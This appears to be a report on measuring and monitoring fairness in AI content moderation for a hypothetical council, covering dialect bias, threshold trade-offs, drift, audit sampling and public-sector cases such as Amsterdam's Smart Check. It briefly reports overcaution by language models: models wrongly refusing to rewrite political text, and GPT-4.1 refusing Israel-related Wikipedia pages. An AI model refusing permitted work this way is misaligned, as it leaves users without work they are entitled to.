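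In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and compared their errors by the dialect of the tweets' authors. One classifier marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because the people who labelled that collection had marked most of its tweets in African American English as offensive.

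The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, they said yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the result casts doubt on every figure in Marlford's table, because *C*, *W*, *M* and *K* all depend on someone deciding which comments break the rules. If the council's staff make the same mistakes about group B's English as the tool, they will record its false flags as correct and the tool will look fair.

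Jigsaw altered Perspective to reduce its bias against identity terms, but Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* that the bias persisted. They inserted 2,671 words from news programmes into five neutral sentences. "Gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women" each raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more.

Hede and colleagues also had people rate 219 extracts from three American programmes for incivility on a scale from 1 to 10. An extract from Fox News that called people "psychos" averaged 8.13, and Perspective gave it 0.80 out of 1. A sarcastic extract about the president from the left-leaning channel MSNBC averaged 7.75, but Perspective gave it only 0.15. These scores suggest how a tool that catches name-calling but misses sarcasm can treat two political sides differently, even if its developers never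 thought about politics. The extracts came from a single month, so they do not show that Perspective generally favours one side.

#### Language models

Large language models use context far better than those classifiers did, but recent tests still find uneven errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences were designed to resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives results for two of the systems, both language models built for safety screening.

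| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless sentences flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful sentences missed | PolyGuard: harmless sentences flagged | PolyGuard: hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems falsely flag less in Hindi than in any other language, but they also miss much of the hate written in it, so false flags alone would make Hindi look like the best-treated language. PolyGuard falsely flags more in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate there than in any language except Hindi. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard separated hateful from harmless sentences much better than a smaller version in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi, so the better model did not close the gap.

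A council should expect far lower rates than these, because the sentences were chosen to be difficult and both models were built to screen requests to chatbots, not public comments. All three researchers run or advise a company that sells harm detection and would benefit if buyers accepted their argument, but the test did not include the company's products and the figures come from public data.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that models with similar macro-F1 scores made opposite kinds of errors when detecting sexism in Arabic. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, could flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as a compliment or as advice on how women should behave. A council that chose between them by score alone would not know whether it was more likely to remove acceptable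 posts by religious residents or leave women exposed to sexist ones. Translating the instructions into Arabic might not help, since models did better with an English prompt than an Arabic one in 34 of 40 comparisons.

The recent evidence on dialect is less direct, because neither of the following studies involved moderation. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared sentences in seven regional dialects with their standard German equivalents. Every model they tested linked the dialect speakers with negative adjectives and carried the bias into decisions about them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate paired tweets in standard and African American English on 12 traits, and reports more bias when a model is given both versions together. Bui and colleagues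 also found that explicitly labelling people as dialect speakers made the models more biased. Sap and colleagues found the reverse with human raters, so Marlford should not assume that labelling group B's dialect for the tool will help.

How a model treats political viewpoints depends heavily on its instructions. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, told six open models to classify the same content while adopting invented personas, chosen because they produced extreme answers to a political questionnaire. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of statements as hateful with authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% with libertarian-left ones. Its accuracy was 78.9% and 77.9% respectively, so someone checking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the difference. On hate speech about political groups, the models also tended to defend their persona's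 side and play down attacks on the other. No council would knowingly give its tool a political persona, but a supplier's standard instructions may describe a role for the model, and Marlford should ask to see them.

Political content may be difficult for these models even without a persona. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text in civil language. Across five languages other than English, they wrongly refused most often when the text concerned political ideologies. Refusing to rewrite a text is not the same as flagging it, but the finding may still be relevant because consultation pages are largely political.

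The choice of supplier also affects who is protected from abuse. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, which combined the same hateful phrases with 125 groups and included harmless sentences for comparison. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.81 when they attacked Christians and 0.42 when they attacked "woke people". Mistral's tool gave 0.97 and 0.94. OpenAI's lower score for "woke people" may be deliberate, since many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political opinion. But Marlford's rule forbids abuse on any grounds, so a tool built on such a definition would miss political abuse that the council had promised to remove. The systems tested are no longer the newest, and a council would have to repeat the comparison on the one it buys.

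### How reducing one unfairness can increase another

Suppose Marlford responds to group B's complaints by raising the threshold for flagging comments in the group's dialect, and false flags fall from 135 to 40. That is 4% of the group's acceptable comments, the same rate as for group A. But the tool will also miss more comments that break the rules. If it now catches 25 of the group's 50 rule-breaking comments instead of 40, another 15 stay up. People often quarrel with their neighbours, so many of the targets will probably belong to group B too, and the change that lets the group speak more freely will also leave it less protected from abuse.

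Applying a single threshold to everyone also makes this trade, without anyone choosing it. One system that Sabadin and colleagues tested was a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5 in every language. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The threshold was therefore lenient in French, where the classifier flagged 42% of harmless sentences and missed 54% of hateful ones, and strict in Portuguese, where it flagged 58% and missed 25%.

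Commercial services differ in a similar way. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of them in 2024. On a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective falsely flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Google's separate text moderation service missed 35.5% and falsely flagged 39.1%. It did especially badly on sentences about Jewish people, classing 385 of 400 as toxic although half of the 400 were harmless. A council that switched from Perspective to this service to protect Jewish residents would have caught more antisemitism but also flagged almost all harmless posts about them.

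A better tool can reduce both errors, which a different threshold cannot do. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples of identity terms, the spread of false-positive rates narrowed and the spread of false-negative rates did not widen. Marlford should therefore first ask its supplier for a tool that handles group B's English accurately. If the supplier has none, officers who know the dialect can review the group's flagged comments, which reduces wrongful removals without lowering the catch rate.

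### The tool's flags and the council's decisions

Residents experience the final decision, and a biased tool does not always produce a biased decision. Dixon and colleagues describe a tool that scores comments containing "gay" too highly. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, it silences people who use the word. If staff instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, they publish acceptable comments containing the word sooner than the rest.

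In Marlford, the result depends on how many false flags the officer confirms. If the officer confirms 30% of them in both groups, the council removes 102 of group A's acceptable comments, or 1.2%, and about 40 of group B's, or 4.1%. Review makes both rates much lower, but group B's is still more than three times group A's. An officer who knew the dialect well and confirmed only 9% of the false flags on group B would lower its rate to 1.2%, the same as group A's. An officer who found the dialect hard to read and confirmed 60% would remove 81 of group B's acceptable comments, or 8.1%, nearly seven times group A's rate.

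Staff can also create a gap where the tool has none. Suppose the supplier repairs the tool so that it falsely flags 5% of acceptable comments in each group, but the officer still confirms 30% of those flags for group A and 60% for group B. The council then wrongly removes 1.5% of group A's acceptable comments and 3% of group B's. The supplier could truthfully report that its tool was fair. An officer might do this without conscious prejudice, through the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc observed.

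The council still needs figures for the tool's recommendations, because otherwise it cannot tell whether to replace the tool or train the officer. If the site hides flagged comments until they are reviewed, false flags also matter even when the officer corrects them. Because the officer sees only flagged comments, review cannot reduce the 40% of abuse aimed at group B that the tool does not flag. Review can only increase the share of abuse that stays up, when the officer wrongly restores a comment that the tool had caught.

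### When the rule itself is unfair

Wrongful removals, misses and precision all measure errors against the council's rule, so none of them can show that the rule itself is bad. Marlford forbids abuse of identifiable people. An officer who applies this rule correctly will remove an insult to a named councillor but keep "Everyone on the Fairfield estate is a scrounger", because it identifies nobody. Even if the tool and staff made no errors, Marlford would protect its own politicians from abuse better than it protected the residents of a poor estate.

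A rule can also remove too much, as when NHS.UK's ban on naming staff kept out thanks as well as complaints. A ban on swearing would most affect people who swear among friends without meaning harm. Removal rates are crude, but they are useful here because they do not depend on the rule being right. If the council removed group B's comments twice as often, and every removal was correct under the rule, it would have to examine the rule.

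A council does not always have to change a rule that affects one group more than others. A ban on threats mainly affects people who make threats, and that wrongs nobody. The senior official who approved the rules should ask what the rule is for and whether different wording would achieve the same purpose while burdening the group less, preferably after hearing from the residents affected.

If Marlford extended its rule to cover abuse of groups, the comment about scroungers would be removed. But the tool would also start searching for hostile comments that mention the Fairfield estate, and the people who mention the estate most often are its residents.

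## Why fairness has to be checked continuously, and how

Suppose Marlford's tool falsely flags comments from the Fairfield estate no more often than comments from elsewhere. The council then extends its rule, and the tool starts falsely flagging residents' angry comments about their own estate. The council's pre-launch test still shows no gap. This is drift, a change in the content, the rules, the tool or the staff that makes earlier test results unreliable.

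### How a launch test goes out of date

*Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderating by precedent, notes that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter a language model's decisions on the same content. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that retraining a model for new policies can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses some of what it had learned before.

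Language changes too. "Gammon" meant ham before it also became a political insult, and a tool with older training data may miss the insult. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on text from outside their training period. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested new vocabulary by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their decision more than 10% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so 9.4% of the time.

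A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues is weaker evidence of drift than it appears. They scored the models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022, and GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 76% to 60%. But F1 drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if a tool's error rates stay the same, and the hateful share of the sample seems to have fallen from about 50% to 29%. That estimate comes from the scores of one small model that apparently labelled every post harmless. GPT-4o's own scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while it wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. Marlford should therefore track its tool's error rates separately instead of relying on F1.

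AI-written submissions can also distort the figures. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, a Californian air-quality agency received about 20,000 emails, possibly written with AI, before its board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against phasing out gas appliances. The agency asked about 175 of the apparent senders whether they had written to it. Of the five who replied, three said no. The agency has not established that AI wrote the emails.

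If a similar campaign posted 4,000 polite comments supporting Marlford's bus cut and the tool flagged none of them, the false-flag rate for supporters would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Each real supporter would be as likely to be flagged as before, but the tool would now appear biased against opponents. Likewise, if some people in group B began polishing their English with a chatbot, the group's false-flag rate would fall, but those who still wrote unaided would be wrongly flagged as often as before.

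#### Changes by the supplier

A supplier can change a tool without telling its users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Google's Perspective API to rescore about 99,000 short texts that it had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A website with its threshold at 0.5 would have lost nearly half its flags on such content. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises Google's Jigsaw unit for retraining Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version.

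Language models also change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked several models to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more pages related to Israel. An agency using that model would have had no warning that the model's treatment of a topic had changed, although refusing to repeat an encyclopedia page is different from flagging a comment.

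Switching models has similar effects. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 mostly gave the same posts the same labels, but that their differences were systematic. Gemini 3.5 classed many posts as merely rude that Gemma 4 had classed as intolerant or threatening. A council that treats those categories differently could remove less abuse after switching from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5, without changing its rules.

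Many websites now have to replace Perspective because it is closing. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will end after 31 December and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate directly. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users advise one another to move to language models. A council that does so should first run both tools on the same few hundred comments, because nobody will be able to reproduce Perspective's scores after it closes. It also has to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.70 may mean something quite different on the new tool.

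#### Changes in staff, and learning from past decisions

Marlford's fairness also depends on who works there. If an officer who confirms 9% of the false flags on group B leaves and the successor confirms 60%, the council wrongly removes 8.1% of the group's acceptable comments instead of 1.2%, even with the same tool. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed over time, so that they were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the classifier at identifying abusive tweets. There is little evidence on how real moderators' accuracy changes.

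Retraining the tool on the council's own decisions can make an existing bias worse. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) points out that an automated moderator's norms depend on the judgements in its training data. Suppose Marlford trains a classifier on a year of decisions in which the officer confirmed 30% of each group's false flags. In that year's log, the council removed 5.2% of group A's comments and 7.7% of group B's. Group B broke the rules slightly less often than group A, but the classifier may learn to treat group B's dialect as a sign of rule-breaking. If the council then tests the classifier against the same log, it will count the old mistakes as correct answers.

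### What the ordinary records leave out

Marlford's log covers only the comments the tool flagged, so the 100 misses are not in it. Koshy and colleagues note that where moderators can choose which cases to decide, their log is not even a random sample of the queue.

Appeals are not a reliable way to detect unfairness, because some people are more likely to appeal than others. If the officer confirms 30% of the false flags, the council wrongly removes 102 of group A's 8,500 acceptable comments and about 40 of group B's 1,000. It is then more than three times as likely to remove an acceptable comment from group B. Suppose people in group A appeal one in ten of these removals, but people in group B appeal only one in 40 because they find the formal notice harder to follow. The council then receives about ten appeals from group A and one from group B. That is one appeal for every 850 acceptable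 comments from group A and one for every 1,000 from group B, so the council may think it treats group B slightly better.

People whose comments are often removed may also stop posting. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) tries to predict which users will abandon a platform after moderators intervene. In Marlford, suppose 300 of group B's 1,000 acceptable comments come from the residents with the strongest dialect, and the tool falsely flags 81 of these and 54 of the other 700. If the residents with the strongest dialect stop posting, the group's false-flag rate falls from 13.5% to 7.7%, and the manager may report an improvement. To detect such departures, the council could compare how often people in each group post again after a removal and after the officer keeps a flagged comment.

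### Random samples and blind review

Marlford can find these hidden errors by checking randomly chosen comments. Each quarter, it could sample comments the tool did not flag, flagged comments the officer kept, and removed comments. Software should select the samples, because a manager picking by hand will tend to choose comments with problems they already know about.

Two people then judge each comment against the rule, without seeing the score, the recommendation, the officer's decision or the author's name. At least one of them should know group B's dialect, so that the pair does not repeat the tool's mistakes. If they disagree, the panel decides. Another member of staff separately records how the comment is written, which side it takes on the bus route, and whom any abuse targets.

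The calculation must account for how the council drew the sample. If staff read half of the removed comments but only one in 20 of the unflagged ones, each removed comment counts for two and each unflagged comment for 20. Without these weights, removals would seem much more common than they are.

The manager calculates each group's error rates separately for the tool's flags and for the council's final decisions, to see whether the tool or the officer is causing any gap.

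#### How many comments to read

A small gap takes more comments to detect than a large one. If *p* and *q* are the two groups' error rates, the number of comments needed from each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (80% power). The table shows the formula's results for Marlford, assuming comments arrive evenly through the year.

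| Gap to detect | Comments needed from or about each group | Time for Marlford to receive enough |
|---|---|---|
| False flags of 4% and 13.5% | 135 acceptable comments | 7 weeks |
| False flags of 4% and 8% | 550 acceptable comments | 29 weeks |
| Wrongful removals of 1.2% and 4.1% | 480 acceptable comments | 25 weeks |
| Misses of 16% and 40%, by target of abuse | 51 rule-breaking comments | 33 weeks, if staff read every comment |

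The council can find the tool's large gap quickly, but a gap of 4% against 8% could last a whole consultation before the council had enough data to confirm it. The gap in final decisions also takes longer to confirm than the gap in flags, because the officer's corrections lower both rates.

Comparing misses is much harder. Only 80 of Marlford's 10,000 comments are abuse aimed at group B, so a random sample would need about 6,400 comments to include 51 of them. Project Catalyst's *Community Moderation Process*, the rules of a community funding scheme, calls for spot checks on 1% to 5% of unflagged reviews. In Marlford, 5% of unflagged comments would be 456, containing about five misses. Checking them might reveal that the tool had stopped catching most abuse, but not which group the misses affected.

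Marlford can instead check for misses with a control set, a fixed collection of several hundred comments with agreed answers, including abuse of different groups. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set over time to detect changes in a tool. Marlford's software could do this every week at almost no cost, and also before any change to the tool, threshold or rule takes effect. Because the comments are fixed, the set will not reveal a problem with new slang. It also does not test the officer, so the council still needs the random samples, and planted cases when staff change.

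### What live testing found in Amsterdam

The best-documented example of a fairness test whose result did not last comes from welfare. Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, not including gender or nationality, and selected anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model and had the city run tests on its results.

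*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025), a translated MIT Technology Review report, states that the city trained the model on 3,400 past applications. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of applicants to investigate.

To measure fairness, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the total number in that group, including those whose applications did deserve investigation. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

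The city then reweighted the training examples. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants, and it did the opposite among the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

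In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations also increased, although the model was meant to reduce them. The model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city politician responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He told the council that he would have found the pilot very hard to justify after seeing such bias.

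Chance may explain some of the reversal. If the model wrongly flagged 16% of men, in line with the earlier test, confirming a rate 22% higher for women would take about 1,850 applications from each sex, more than the whole pilot included. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. That could explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged.

Amsterdam could stop without establishing the cause, because the model had failed at both of its aims. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly selected women and Dutch people more often. Marlford should likewise measure how fairly its staff decide without the tool, so it knows what it would be returning to. Anyone relying on the register should check the dates, because the Smart Check entry is marked as out of use but still contains the claim from before the pilot and none of the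 pilot's results.

### Limits and the power to suspend

Groot Wassink had the authority to stop the pilot. Before its first test, Marlford should decide who has that authority and which results require them to use it.

Every test can raise a false alarm, so testing more often is not always better. If Marlford compared the two groups every month at 5% significance, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the tool treated both groups equally. It could plan four tests a year and allow each a 1.25% chance of a false alarm, which would keep the chance for the whole year at or below 5%. This changes 1.96 to 2.50 in the formula, so testing for the large gap requires 192 acceptable comments from each group and testing for the small gap requires 781. Group B writes about 250 acceptable comments a quarter, enough to test for the large gap every time but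 not for the small one.

The manager must then keep to the plan. Adding a fifth test because the fourth result was close, or stopping after a good result, would invalidate the calculated chance of a false alarm. This rule applies only to the scheduled comparisons, so it does not prevent an urgent investigation when the control set shows that the tool has changed.

A large agency has the opposite problem, because a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* says the department made 1.4 million advance payments to new claimants in 2024–25. If these were split into two groups of 700,000, a test could reliably distinguish error rates of 4% and 4.1%. A limit should therefore specify the size of the gap as well as the strength of the evidence.

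Marlford might require an investigation whenever a planned test finds a significant gap and one group's false-flag rate is at least twice the other's. If the rate is at least three times as high, the manager would have to suspend the tool that day. Group B's rate is now 3.4 times group A's, so the manager would have to suspend it. A similar gap in wrongful removals would also require action, but if the tool's false-flag rates were similar for both groups, the remedy would be to retrain or replace the reviewer.

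The manager should be able to suspend the tool without anyone else's approval, but only the senior official should be able to restart it, after a new test. The moderator from the neighbouring council should also receive the figures, so that the manager cannot quietly ignore them. An unnecessary suspension would be inconvenient but manageable. Marlford receives about 770 comments in four weeks, which would take the officer 13 hours to read at a minute each.

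An archive or library that checks its whole collection at once needs to test the results before removing anything, because it may not get another chance. Even if only 5% of the Pentagon's 26,000 flagged images had been obvious mistakes, a random sample of 100 would have had an over 99% chance of including at least one.

### Small budgets and missing data

Small agencies may reasonably say they don't have the staff time for this. To get 135 acceptable comments from each group, Marlford would have to read about 284 comments, since some will break the rules. That would take two readers about nine and a half hours in total. Four tests a year with the larger samples would take about 54 hours, which is more than the 15 to 29 hours the officer now spends on flagged comments.

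Councils can finish audits sooner and read fewer comments each by pooling their audits. Five councils of Marlford's size would together receive 550 acceptable comments from group B in about six weeks instead of 29, and each would have to read only about 230 comments for the whole comparison. The councils would have to use the same version of the tool with the same threshold and rule, and their residents would need to have similar dialects. A pooled audit would show little about staff decisions, because an average across five councils could hide one unfair officer.

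A very small council could run the control set every week and check one random sample a year. It would find some gaps late, but it would learn more than from appeals. If it cannot manage even that, it should ask whether it can use the tool responsibly.

Missing data can be a bigger obstacle than reading time. Marlford does not ask residents about their first language or ethnicity, and asking might put people off commenting. Without this data, staff would have to look through about 1,350 comments to find 142 from group B, and would probably misclassify some because a comment's style is an imperfect guide to its author. Viewpoint is easier to record because the form can ask whether the resident supports the cut, but the answer may reveal a political opinion and needs careful protection.

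Paired test comments avoid much of this problem. Marlford could write 100 acceptable comments in standard English and have dialect speakers rewrite them without changing the meaning. Suppose the tool flags only the dialect version in 12 pairs, only the standard version in two, and both versions in two. The false-flag rates are 14% for dialect and 4% for standard English. If dialect made no difference, the 14 pairs with different results should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would happen only about 1.3% of the time. So 100 pairs can reveal a large bias without any data about real residents. However, this method tests only the tool, and invented comments may not be typical of what residents write.

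When an agency holds sensitive data, outsiders can test its system without seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports designed tests of Smart Check, and Amsterdam ran them and returned only totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. An independent auditor working inside the agency could check the figures more thoroughly.

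### Publishing the results and acting on them

No public body, including NHS England, appears to publish repeated fairness results for content moderation. In NHS England's *Driving Responsible Data Science*, a member of its data science team describes AI assurance as "an ongoing process" and not just a checklist. The team was drafting a monitoring framework for language models to help decide when to update or retire a tool.

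The Department for Transport has published checks on a tool that sorts consultation responses by theme. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, people and language models carried out the checks. The tool could misrepresent one group's views to the officials who read its summaries, even though it does not decide whether to keep a response.

The closest public-sector example is the DWP's model for detecting possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was analysing the model's fairness every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The public did not see those weekly results. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis that found significant disparities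 by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The DWP had promised to publish its analysis of bias, but according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, it did not do so in its 2023–24 report. It later published its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis*, covering April 2024 to March 2025. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was still citing this assessment, which was by then more than a year old. The department may well have continued its internal checks, but outsiders cannot tell from an annual figure whether a bias appeared or disappeared between reports.

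Publication does not guarantee action either. New York City requires employers to audit certain hiring tools for bias but does not require them to act if an audit finds it (New York City, 2025). An employer can therefore comply every year while keeping the same biased tool. Marlford could avoid this by publishing its limits before the first test and reporting every planned result, including inconclusive ones. If a result crossed the limit for suspension and the manager left the tool running, councillors would then know to question the manager.
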